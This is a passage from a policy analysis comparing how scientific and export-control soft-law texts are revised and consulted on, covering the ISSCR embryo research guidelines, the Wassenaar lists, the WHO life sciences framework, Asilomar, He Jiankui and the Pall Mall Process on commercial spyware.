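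The ISSCR issued its first guidelines in 2006 and major revisions in 2016 and 2021. No court enforces them, but people in the field have regarded them as close to customary law since 2006, according to *Mending the Gaps* (2022), which compares the guidelines with policy in 46 European countries.

New laboratory techniques prompted the 2021 revision. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou et al., 2021) describes how researchers had learned to keep human embryos alive in culture for up to 14 days. They had also made structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, known as embryo models, and had made progress towards producing eggs and sperm from stem cells. The 2016 text was hard to apply to embryo models because it relied on whether a structure had "organismal potential", which proved hard to define, and counted time from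 fertilization, which never happens in a model.

The society set up a task force under the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge and assigned embryo research to a working group of eleven scientists and ethicists. The group debated for 14 months and settled its recommendations by consensus. The full task force, the society's board, its ethics committee and some invited regulatory and ethics experts then reviewed the recommendations, and the text went to outside peer reviewers. The board adopted it in December 2020.

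Users learned of the new version in May 2021, when the society posted it on its website and task force members explained it in scientific journals. According to the ISSCR (2021), the revision took two years and involved peer reviewers from 14 countries. Nearly everyone who took part was a specialist of some kind.

### The 14-day limit, kept in 2016 and dropped in 2021

The most contested change concerned how long researchers may grow a human embryo in the laboratory. For about forty years the customary limit had been 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (the first sign of the body axis), whichever came first. Clark and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it falls before the nervous system begins to form, and after it an embryo can no longer split into twins. It also restricted researchers very little, because until recently no laboratory could keep an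 embryo alive for much more than a week.

In 2016 the ISSCR kept the 14-day limit on culturing human embryos by listing longer culture as a prohibited activity. It cited a broad international consensus that such experiments lacked a compelling scientific rationale, raised substantial ethical concerns or were illegal in many countries. Researchers later grew monkey embryos for up to 21 days, which suggested that human embryos could also survive past the limit.

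The arguments in the 2021 working group for keeping the limit for the time being were that the second week of development had only just become open to study, that scientists owed the public an account of what they had learned from the first, and that culture methods needed more work. The arguments for extending it were the possible medical benefits and how little anyone knows about development between the second and fourth weeks. Most members favoured extension and some dissented, but all eventually agreed to take longer culture off the prohibited list. They did so partly because the society's guidelines came up for revision only every five years, and the group felt that the public discussion should start now.

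The ISSCR's new text set no new upper limit on how long embryos may be cultured, but it attached conditions to longer culture. National academies, funders and regulators should first lead a public conversation about it. If a country's public broadly supports longer culture and local rules permit it, a specialised committee may consider individual projects. The committee should check that the scientific aim justifies the extra time and that the researchers use as few embryos as possible.

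### The dispute over consultation

Johnston, Baylis and Greely objected to the missing age limit in *ISSCR: grave omission of age limit for embryo research* (2021). They hold different views on embryo research, but they agreed that embryos at some stage become too developed to experiment on, and that scientists should reassure the public that they accept this. Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, asked on American public radio whether researchers could now study embryos up to 20 or 24 weeks. Lovell-Badge called attempts to set a new limit "difficult and a little pointless".

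The Center for Genetics and Society, a US advocacy group, published the fullest criticism in *Dropping Limits, Pushing Envelopes* (2021). It said that the ISSCR had drawn up its recommendations without any public consultation, while repeatedly stressing the importance of public support. It also claimed that every change of category made the rules more permissive. Heritable genome editing, for example, moved from "prohibited" to a new category of research "currently not permitted", which the group interpreted as a step towards approval. The 2021 definition of prohibited research also dropped the 2016 definition's mention of illegality in many jurisdictions, although more than 70 countries ban heritable editing.

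The society's supporting article said that "building pressure" made a change to the 14-day limit necessary. The Center also looked at the article's evidence for this pressure, which came from a member of the society's own committee and two papers that advocated the change. Others raised milder concerns. Kirstin Matthews, a policy scholar at Rice University, said that the society should have engaged the public while considering the changes. The embryologist Daniel Brison warned scientists against appearing to change the rule just because they could now break it.

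Lovell-Badge had argued for the new approach in *Nature* when the guidelines appeared. He said that legal bans are appealingly simple but leave the public worse off and are more vulnerable to dogma, whereas guidelines from scientific societies can reassure both scientists and the public. He also complained about the money and time that public engagement takes. The working group wrote at the same time that each country should hold a public discussion before any such experiment begins, and it warned scientists not to assume the public would agree.

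This is a fair answer to the fear that laboratories would quietly start growing older embryos, but it does not address the order of events. The society removed the prohibition before it called for a debate, so a sceptical public would have to argue for restoring a limit that the profession had already dropped. The charge of convenience is harder to prove. The profession did want the change, and it came soon after the limit began to matter in practice, but *Mending the Gaps* notes that the society consistently asked for closer scrutiny of embryo models than national laws might require.

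### The 2025 update for embryo models

The 2021 guidelines divided embryo models into two kinds. "Integrated" models contained the cells that form the embryo and its supporting tissues, such as the placenta, and needed full review by a specialised committee. "Non-integrated" models lacked some of the supporting tissues, and researchers normally only had to report them. When the task force made this distinction, few papers on embryo models existed, and most used mouse cells.

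The distinction between integrated and non-integrated models lasted four years. Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, explain that researchers later built human models that skip an early stage of development. Some models form organised, embryo-like structures without the cells that give rise to the placenta. Under the 2021 rules, these would count as non-integrated and could escape full review, however complex they became. Scientists, funders and journals found the categories increasingly hard to apply.

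This time the society revised only one topic. Its executive appointed a working group under the same two chairs as in 2021. The deliberations took a year, according to BioNews (*ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*). The society presented the group's recommendations at a webinar in April (BioNews, *Event review*, 2025), and the group published them in June. In August the ISSCR (2025) released the new text and said it would use targeted updates again. The table shows the working group's classification, which the society largely adopted.

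| Research | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, patterned colonies of stem cells | Report to the committee | Exempt from specialised review |
| Gastruloids, 3D models that lack some supporting tissues | Report to the committee | Full review |
| Blastoids, models of the embryo just before implantation | Full review | Full review |
| Placing a human embryo model in a uterus | Prohibited | Prohibited |
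| Growing a model towards viability in an artificial system | No specific rule | Prohibited |

Researchers whose work needs full review must explain why a simpler model would not be enough and set an end point tied to a stage of development. The working group also wanted them to report to the committee as the experiments proceed, and it ruled out open-ended culture.

Most of these changes tightened the rules, which counts against the view that the profession only loosens rules when it revises them. The drafters also sought somewhat more outside input. Clark and colleagues say they held discussions with a wide range of stakeholders and drew on a UK code of practice that had incorporated public input. But the update applied only to embryo models and did not change the decision critics had complained about most, which concerned real embryos beyond 14 days.

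Eleven months later, *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* (Lewis and Holm, 2026) identified further gaps. Committees usually examine one protocol at a time. A laboratory could develop a placenta-like tissue in one project and a model of the womb lining in another, both exempt from specialised review, and only later combine them with an embryo model, so the committee might see the plan late or in pieces. Lewis and Holm want researchers to consult the committee once they plan to combine such parts, without putting ordinary tissue research through full review. They also ask the society to clarify the boundary between an embryo model and a model of a single structure, and to give ethical reasons for its time limits. They agree that the 2025 text is an improvement.

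### National rules that did not move with the guidelines

The guidelines changed twice in just over four years, while national law mostly did not. The national policies of 11 research-intensive countries do not mention embryo models, which do not fit neatly into the existing legal categories. The guidelines give committees in these countries useful detail that open-ended national rules lack, but in some areas they appear to conflict with national policy. Where nobody reviews the law, researchers may follow the guidelines even though these do not necessarily reflect local history or values. France and Israel reduce this risk by requiring their legislatures to review the law.

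The European comparison supports the same conclusion. *Mending the Gaps* found the 14-day limit throughout the European Union, in both permissive and restrictive countries. France wrote it into law in 2021, the year the ISSCR dropped it. Almost half of the European countries also prohibit some forms of mixing human and animal embryos or cells, whereas the ISSCR guidelines exempt laboratory culture of such embryos from specialised review.

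The 2021 decision therefore changed little in countries with a statutory limit. It mattered more in the United States, where research institutions often look to the ISSCR when deciding what to allow, and a privately funded team might get permission from its own institution. Governments have been more willing to draw on the guidance on embryo models. *Human stem cell-based embryo models: innovation, ethics, and policy* reports that France has adapted the society's recommendations and that groups in Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK have made similar proposals. Australian law, by contrast, treats certain models as equivalent to embryos, a position the society rejects.

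### A year in the life of the Wassenaar lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the body through which Western states restricted high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in 1993 and reached consensus on it in December 1995, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. One aim was to ease Russia's access to the world market in high technology, and Russia became a member.

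The list is revised on an annual schedule. A government can propose a change if it thinks an entry is missing or out of date, and technical specialists from the member governments discuss the proposal in an Experts Group. The annual plenary in Vienna adopts the change if no member government objects. Companies have no seat at these meetings, so they depend on their own governments to consult them.

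Users can see the changes almost immediately. The 2025 plenary ended on 4 December, and according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), an export-control bulletin from the University of Liège, the new lists appeared the next day with a summary of the changes. The members also brief governments outside the arrangement.

Companies, though, have to obey national law, which governments take much longer to change. Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted the 2025 decisions on 14 September 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then had two months to object. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the revised list took effect on 20 November. The changes therefore applied to EU exporters almost a year after the plenary agreed them in December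 2025.

### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2017

In December 2013 the members extended the lists to internet surveillance systems and items related to "intrusion software", according to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Intrusion software is software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections to extract data or take control of a program. Human rights groups had documented sales of such tools to repressive governments. The controls apply to the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

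Security researchers soon objected to the control on technology. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the details to the manufacturer, which may be in another country. Teams responding to an attack exchange similar material across borders, sometimes within hours. Read literally, the control could require an export licence for these exchanges. A spyware vendor and a researcher reporting a flaw may use the same techniques, so a technical description of the product could not easily distinguish them.

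The dispute peaked in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the entry. After companies and researchers submitted hundreds of mostly critical comments, the US government set the rule aside and sought to renegotiate the entry in Vienna. It failed to get the changes it wanted in 2016, but in December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The US version of the control took effect only in 2022.

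Correcting the entry took four annual plenaries, even though many governments had no wish to hinder defensive research. The main mistake was too little consultation. Government experts had written the entry with the spyware market in mind, and many of the people it would affect learned about it only when a national authority tried to apply it. The correction then needed every member's agreement. Outside the arrangement, France and the United Kingdom now lead the Pall Mall Process, which addresses commercial hacking tools.

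### What consensus has allowed since 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement still adopted some new controls after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to its public statements, although many observers expected it to deadlock. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) lists new controls on supersonic flight technology and on a type of submarine motor. The 2022 plenary was the first since 2019 because of the pandemic. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) mentions new controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports that members added controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing.

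The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists no new controls. The members updated entries on lasers, cameras and other goods, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lighting that no longer had military significance. Several of the changes that reached EU law in November 2026 were relaxations. For example, exporters of rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only for cells above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. Relaxations are probably easier to agree on than new restrictions, since exporters in every member state can benefit.

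Members seem to have failed to reach consensus on the technologies that many of them now care about most. In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements which proposals failed or who opposed them, so they cannot check how often Russia used its veto or whether other members had their own doubts. EU governments still took the problem seriously enough to find a way around it.

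EU law allows the Commission to add an item to the common list only if doing so reflects a commitment the member states have accepted under an export-control regime or a treaty. On 23 May 2025 the member states confirmed commitments of their own on items caught in the deadlock. The Commission then listed these items in a new "500 series", which includes quantum computers and very powerful chips. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes this as a way to sidestep Russia's veto. Stratfor's *EU: Brussels Exercises New Export Control Powers Under Economic Security Strategy* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the Commission had never before added items outside the usual Wassenaar process.

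The second round followed within a year, with member states accepting further commitments in April 2026 and the controls taking effect in November. The first round covered chips with a total processing performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The second lowers the threshold to 1,600 for data-centre chips with enough performance per unit of area, and it adds several kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Commission also narrowed one of its own entries. Quantum computers remain on the list, but the general entry on technology for developing and using them no longer applies. Correcting that entry took about a year, compared with four years for intrusion software.

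This faster process covers fewer countries. Of the 42 Wassenaar members, 26 belong to the EU, and the other 16 had no vote on the new entries. A buyer refused by an EU exporter can try a supplier in one of those 16 countries, unless that country adopts a similar control. Norway copies the EU list into its own regulations, so the controls apply there too.

Some governments have considered a larger breakaway. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), drawing on an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports discussions of a "Wassenaar minus one". US and EU officials debated at a meeting in January 2024 whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it. Russia was still listed as a participant in December 2025.

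The example of the Australia Group, which handles chemical and biological goods, suggests that consensus is only part of the problem, and that a veto does less damage when the members broadly agree on whom they want to keep the goods from. The group also decides by consensus and has about as many members as Wassenaar, but Russia is not one of them. The Australia Group (2025) reported representatives from 42 countries and the EU at its plenary in Sydney. The group recently tightened its control on machines that build DNA and RNA by lowering the threshold for the continuous chains they can make from more than 1,500 bases to 500.

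### The WHO's review and the revision intervals compared

The WHO promised to review its framework three to five years after publishing it in September 2022, so the review is due between September 2025 and September 2027. More than a year into that period, there is no clear public sign that the review has begun. The Uganda pilot, the online course and the planned tool for evaluating national practice all help countries apply the existing text. They could also supply evidence for a revision if the WHO collects and publishes the results. The WHO is not yet late, and even a review in 2027 would come after a much shorter gap than the twelve years between its 2010 guidance and the framework.

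If the WHO reviews the framework in 2027, it could still decide to change nothing or spend several more years on a new version. Governments have less reason to base detailed procedures on a text that may soon change, but a laboratory that follows an outdated text may miss new hazards.

The table sets these intervals beside what each design gives up. The last column is a judgement based on the cases above.

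| Text | Revision interval | Who must agree | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR guidelines, full revision | About every five years | The society's board | Speed, since new embryo models overtook the 2021 categories within four years; also legitimacy, since the public had no formal part in 2021 |
| ISSCR guidelines, targeted update | As the science requires; first used in 2025 | The society's board | Stability, since a project's review category can change between full revisions |
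| Wassenaar Arrangement control lists | Every year | All 42 member governments | Speed on disputed items, since one government can block a new entry or a correction |
| Australia Group control lists | Every year | All member governments | Legitimacy among states outside the group, which have no vote |
| EU-only "500 series" | Every year so far, since 2025 | EU member states and the Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Legitimacy among the other Wassenaar members |
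| WHO framework | Review three to five years after publication | The WHO | Speed, since a new hazard may have to wait years for the review |

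## Who takes part in writing the rules

The disputes over the stem cell guidelines and the Wassenaar entry on intrusion software were both partly about who had been consulted. The security researchers knew something that the Wassenaar drafters did not, while many of the stem cell society's critics thought that scientists had no right to settle the matter alone.

### Information, legitimacy and compliance

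Drafters usually give three reasons for inclusive engagement, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Participation may improve the information behind a text. Showing this would require comparing the drafts before and after a consultation, tracing the changes to particular comments, and checking whether users later found fewer mistakes. The number of responses is weak evidence, because the drafters may have ignored them all.

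It may also make the text more legitimate, meaning that people accept it as fairly made even if they dislike the result. Evidence of this has to come from those who lost the argument or took no part, because participants who got what they wanted will nearly always call the process fair.

The hardest claim to establish is that people comply more readily with rules they helped to write. A government that joins a drafting group may already have good rules at home, so, as with the WHO's pilot countries, a proper test needs a comparison with similar governments that did not take part.

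These aims can also conflict. A company that sells hacking tools to abusive governments knows a great deal about the trade, and its conduct needs to change more than anyone's. But if it helps write the rules, its victims may not accept them.

### Asilomar, 1975

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew, for example, whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could harm people. Scientists observed the pause, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume the experiments. About 150 scientists attended, plus a few lawyers and journalists (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*).

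The organisers chose the participants, most of whom were molecular biologists. Nobody represented laboratory technicians or the people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers also limited the agenda to accidental hazards, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The narrow agenda made agreement much easier, but the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, had already begun a secret programme to use the new biology in weapons.

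The participants agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk, on a scale from minimal to high. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They deferred the most dangerous work, including experiments with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In 1976 the NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

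Asilomar offers some evidence that information from outsiders is valuable. According to several accounts, the lawyers focused the scientists' attention by telling them they could be liable for an accident. Asilomar is also one of the better examples of compliance, since researchers kept to the 1974 pause without any sanction. But the pause lasted only months, and the field was small enough for colleagues to notice violations. After 1976 the NIH could withhold money, so later compliance is weaker evidence that it mattered who wrote the rules.

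The Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA was weakest on legitimacy. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had made public policy in private. The next year, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium and appointed a panel of residents to review the plan. After months of hearings, the panel let the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. The residents added little to the scientists' rules, but the city had now made the decision itself.

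Berg defended the Asilomar conference in *Nature* in 2008, writing that scientists had gained public trust by raising the danger themselves. He doubted that the method would work for newer disputes, where commercial interests and ethical conflicts go deeper. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is its model of scientific self-regulation, which people still hold up for others to copy, rather than its specific rules. Hurlbut accepts that this model may win public acquiescence for a while but blames it for "reactive distrust" in the long run. The Cambridge moratorium fits that claim, but one city's reaction in the 1970s is weak evidence of a fifty-year pattern.

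The organisers of the anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried to correct both omissions. They invited 300 people from six continents (*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Los Angeles Review of Books). The agenda included biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms (*2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, Science History Institute). One interviewee told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers alone should not decide how science moves forward, and that he could hardly imagine another Asilomar because the tools have become cheap and widely available.

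The wider invitation had limits. A contributor to ISAAA AfriCenter described being one of the few Africans at the 2025 meeting. Kosmehl (2025), from the campaign Save Our Seeds, attended on a grant as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders". GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, objected that journalists had to register with the organisers. Unlike in 1975, when participants had to agree on rules before they could return to their experiments, nobody's work depended on what the 2025 participants decided.

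### How the WHO consulted on its 2022 framework

The WHO drew on a much wider group for its framework on the life sciences. In 2020 it held three dialogues with science academies and councils, publishers and editors, and research funders. Participants at a consultative meeting in March 2021 discussed the framework's scope, terminology and main elements. The WHO then set up three working groups, on values and principles, on governance tools, and on education and engagement. They presented their findings at a second meeting in September.

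Two more groups followed. One wrote the glossary and combined the earlier groups' work, and the other developed the scenarios, including the gene drive against black rats. In February 2022 the WHO posted the draft online for three weeks of public comment, then sent it to outside reviewers. Canada's foreign ministry helped pay for the work. The WHO published the framework that September with the names of everyone who had served on the groups, so readers can check how inclusive the groups were.

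By a count of those names, 46 people served on the five groups. Twenty-seven worked in North America or western Europe, some of them for international bodies based there. Eight had posts at African institutions. One of those eight was among the 13 members of the group on values, and six were among the 27 people who wrote the scenarios. People from African institutions therefore had a larger part in illustrating the framework than in choosing its principles. The framework has a checklist for the private sector, but almost no one in the groups came from a company. One exception was a Swiss biosafety consultant.

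All three external peer reviewers had some connection to the project. Michele Garfinkel had taken part in the 2020 dialogues, Alta Charo had taken part in the September 2021 meeting, and Glaudina Loots worked in the same South African government department as a member of the values group. All three were well qualified, and people who know a text's history can review it well, but they were less likely than reviewers without such connections to question its basic approach.

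Consultation of this kind can change definitions, examples and emphasis. For example, a biosafety officer can tell the drafters that a checklist assumes equipment her laboratory does not have, and they can rewrite it. The WHO said that online comments had contributed to the framework, but it did not publish an account of which comments led to which changes. The claim about better information is therefore plausible but hard to verify. All five groups had finished before the public saw the draft, and three weeks is a short time for a ministry or a patients' group to propose a different approach.

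In WHO's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences*, the experts recommended that member states introduce and enforce comprehensive policies, including laws and regulations. The WHO could only pass this advice on, and more consultation could not have changed its powers. This may be why national oversight can score very low despite a broad consultation.

### Genome editing before and after He Jiankui

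The WHO took part of its approach from earlier guidance on human genome editing, which followed the best-known breach of soft law in the life sciences. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in ways later generations can inherit. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, the United Kingdom and China held an international summit on it in Washington. The organising committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The committee also wanted regulatory oversight, but it did not say who would judge whether this consensus existed.

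In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection in such cases. The news came out just before the second international summit on human genome editing, in Hong Kong. The summit's organising committee called the work irresponsible and said it failed to conform with international norms. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned it in an open letter.

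The Chinese authorities suspended the work and investigated. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and convicted two colleagues. The court found that they had forged ethical review documents. Since March 2021 China's criminal code has banned implanting an edited human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

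The WHO appointed an 18-member advisory committee, which consulted widely for two years and published a governance framework and recommendations in July 2021. The committee wanted a registry of clinical trials and a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe research. Such a channel might have mattered in 2018, because several scientists abroad had learned of the plan or the pregnancy but not alerted any authority.

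People understandably treat the case as a failure of soft law. He Jiankui knew what the scientific academies had said and went ahead. He had co-written ethical principles for such work, which a journal published that same week and later retracted. The 2015 statement assigned nobody to detect breaches, and its condition of societal consensus was so vague that a determined researcher could persuade himself he had met it.

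But since 2003, China's health ministry had prohibited clinics from manipulating the genes of human embryos for reproduction. The penalties were weak, and He Jiankui's team deceived the people who should have enforced the rules. The regulation failed for much the same reason as the soft law, that nobody was checking. The case therefore does not show that hard law would have succeeded where soft law failed.

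Defenders of soft law are partly right to emphasise that the 2015 summit statement supplied the standard by which the world condemned He Jiankui. The court applied Chinese law, and critics could have objected to the forged documents and the medical risk without any summit. The statement still made it harder for him to present himself as a misunderstood pioneer. In his video, he compared the reaction to the early alarm over Louise Brown, the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation, whose doctors later received great honour. But his peers had already decided that his case was different. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted the summit, which probably helped because nobody could dismiss the standard as foreign.

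A later case is a slightly better test of prevention. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said publicly that he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called such work premature, in line with the WHO's position, and he did not announce any births. The uproar over He Jiankui and the prospect of prison may have deterred him more than any guideline did. Still, he had announced his plans in advance, so officials had a chance to refuse. Soft law seems to have worked better on Rebrikov, who sought permission, than on He Jiankui, who avoided asking for it.

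### The Pall Mall Process

The question of who takes part is most awkward for commercial hacking tools, because the governments that write the rules also buy the tools. These include spyware that can silently take over a phone, and governments have used them against criminals but also against journalists and opposition politicians. The UK and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with what they call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. States, companies and civil society groups signed a declaration with four guiding principles: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency.

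That autumn the two governments consulted on good practice and used a summary of the responses as the basis for negotiating a code for states. Forty-five states and international organisations attended a second conference in Paris in April 2025, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). On the closing day the ministry counted 21 governments in support of the code. The United States, Romania and others joined in the following weeks and months, and the total has since reached 27.

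Under the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), governments should consider the risk of repression before licensing an export and limit each licence to a specific user and a lawful purpose. They should also have an independent authority review their own use of the tools, and they should support victims. The wording is often weaker than the subject matter might suggest. Of the 47 practices listed, 17 begin with "exploring", including one on excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts.

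Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, notes that Israel and India, where important vendors are based, do not take part in the process, and neither does Spain. British intelligence believes that about 100 countries have bought such tools, so most buyers have not signed the code either. Most of the companies that took part were not the ones that had caused concern. The Record names NCC Group, YesWeHack and Thales, none of which markets the kind of service that governments use to pursue critics abroad. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2025), which commented on the draft code for more than 155 technology companies, lists "no offense" among its founding principles.

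Critics fear that if the other vendors were invited, NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, could use the process to restore its reputation and soften the sanctions against it. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the organisers would not consult companies under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating states. Excluding these companies protects the legitimacy of the process but gives up the hope that helping to write the rules would lead them to comply.

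The organisers next sought the industry's views through a UK government consultation on good practice for companies in and around the market. It drew 68 responses, 27 of them from private companies, and showed that companies differed greatly in how well they vetted customers and suppliers. The resulting guidelines appeared at a third conference on 11 November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries attended and only 14 endorsed the text.

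Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*, a Greek report, lists the 14 countries that endorsed the guidelines. Twelve of them were among the 27 supporters of the 2025 code, and the Bahamas and Costa Rica were new. The code's other 15 supporters, including Greece, which has had a major spyware scandal, did not endorse the guidelines. Their reasons are not publicly known.

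Companies that follow the guidelines will vet their customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. They need only "consider" remedies for victims. Governments, not companies, endorsed the guidelines, which set no penalty for companies that ignore them. Any pressure to comply will have to come from states, as buyers and licensing authorities.

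Some evidence suggests that participation changed the text. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute, said that earlier drafts had focused more on national security and that negotiation had brought a better balance with human rights (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). But civil society groups did not get the mandatory kill switches they had asked for, which would let a vendor disable a tool that a customer abused.

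Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, called the process's engagement with civil society "ad hoc and unsystematic". She also argues that the process makes spyware seem normal by anticipating its use instead of questioning it. Greater participation would not necessarily meet this objection, because governments that want to keep the tools and activists who want to ban them disagree about the purpose of the text. Some participants also complained that Britain and France were trying to limit other countries' access to spyware while promoting their own spyware industries.

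Follow-up so far has mostly been help with implementation. France and the UK hold quarterly workshops for the code's signatories, and *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann 2026) explains to them how export controls can apply to these tools. Pytlak says that countries are taking steps at home but that nobody has a clear way to track them, because the process has no reporting mechanism. Without one, nobody can tell whether signatories behave differently from other governments, and any claim about compliance needs that comparison.

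Irresponsible sellers have many opportunities in the spyware market. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites an Atlantic Council count of more than 500 entities in over 40 countries. The vendor QuaDream, for example, founded a reseller to promote its product outside Israel and get around EU export controls. A voluntary code among 27 states will not easily constrain such a company.

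### Broad membership or a demanding text

Drafters who seek everyone's agreement usually have to settle for terms the least willing party will accept. A small group can agree on more, but it controls less of the activity. Which approach does more good depends on what happens outside the group.

Suppose ten countries each make ten risky sales of a hacking tool a year. Three of them would agree to stop eight sales each, while the other seven would agree to stop only two each. A text that all ten can accept prevents 20 of the 100 sales. A stricter text adopted by only the three prevents 24, but only if the refused buyers give up. If half of them buy from one of the other seven countries, the stricter text prevents just 12. It prevents fewer sales than the shared text once more than a sixth of the refused buyers find another supplier.

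The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the right choice depends on the field. A spyware customer can change supplier fairly easily. The biologists at Asilomar had less reason to take their work elsewhere, because most of them depended on a few public funders and on their colleagues' good opinion. A narrow group could therefore write strict rules without driving much of the work away.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed a way around the trade-off in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). They argued that states cooperate more deeply if they start with the most committed and admit others later. The Pall Mall organisers have roughly followed this approach. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, quoted by Panagiotopoulos, says that they sought a small group of like-minded states because earlier cyber initiatives had gathered many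 states and achieved little.

The small group has not yet produced a strong text. The code's supporters include countries that host vendors and countries whose own agencies have abused the tools, so they agree that there is a problem but not on how far to restrict themselves. Paulus thinks governments that see these tools as important to national security are unlikely to accept an accountability mechanism. The contrast between the Wassenaar and Australia groups also suggests that how strict a text can be depends less on how many states negotiate it than on what the most reluctant of them stands to lose.

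Michael Gilligan pointed out in 2004 that the trade-off between wide membership and strong commitments largely depends on everyone having to accept the same terms. If states can take on different levels of duty, a new member need not weaken the commitments of existing members. Genome editing already works somewhat like this, with general WHO guidance for all countries and criminal penalties in some of them. The Pall Mall Process also has two levels in practice, since some states have accepted the code but not the industry guidelines.

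Separate levels do not stop buyers from going elsewhere, so the stricter states would still need leverage over those outside. For spyware, the obvious leverage is their own spending. If the governments that signed the code bought only from vendors that met its standards, companies elsewhere would have a reason to comply even though they were never consulted. So far the signatories have promised only to explore the idea.

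## How voluntary norms gain force, and how far they are followed

The purchasing rule that the Pall Mall signatories have promised to explore is one of several ways to add pressure to follow a voluntary text. Some lead to hardening, in which a voluntary norm becomes a legal duty through a statute, licence, contract or funding condition. Others leave the norm voluntary but make it expensive or embarrassing to ignore.

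Most claims about how well voluntary norms work rest on anecdote, but some figures exist for the screening of DNA orders, the disposal of old satellites and rocket stages, and the yearly declarations that states make under the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Seven routes to expected conduct

| Route | How it adds force | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Funding condition | A funder pays only those who follow the norm | Anyone who does not need the money |
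| Purchasing rule | A large buyer deals only with suppliers that comply | Suppliers with enough other customers |
| Licence | A regulator makes the norm a condition of permission to operate | Operators with a licence from a laxer country |
| Technical standard | Experts turn the norm into requirements that someone can test | Firms whose customers never ask for the standard |
| Insurance | An insurer charges more for risky conduct or refuses cover | Those who go without insurance |
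| Peer pressure | Colleagues, competitors or other states criticise or exclude those who fall short | Those whose conduct nobody can see |
| Statute | A legislature imposes a duty on everyone in its territory | Actors abroad |

The routes overlap in practice. A funder that tells grant holders which suppliers they may use also creates a purchasing rule, which affects suppliers even though they receive no grants.

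Technical standards often make the other routes possible. A guideline to "limit" how long a dead satellite stays in orbit is too vague to enforce. Once engineers have agreed on a number of years and a way to calculate it, a customer can put both in a contract and a regulator can put them in a licence.

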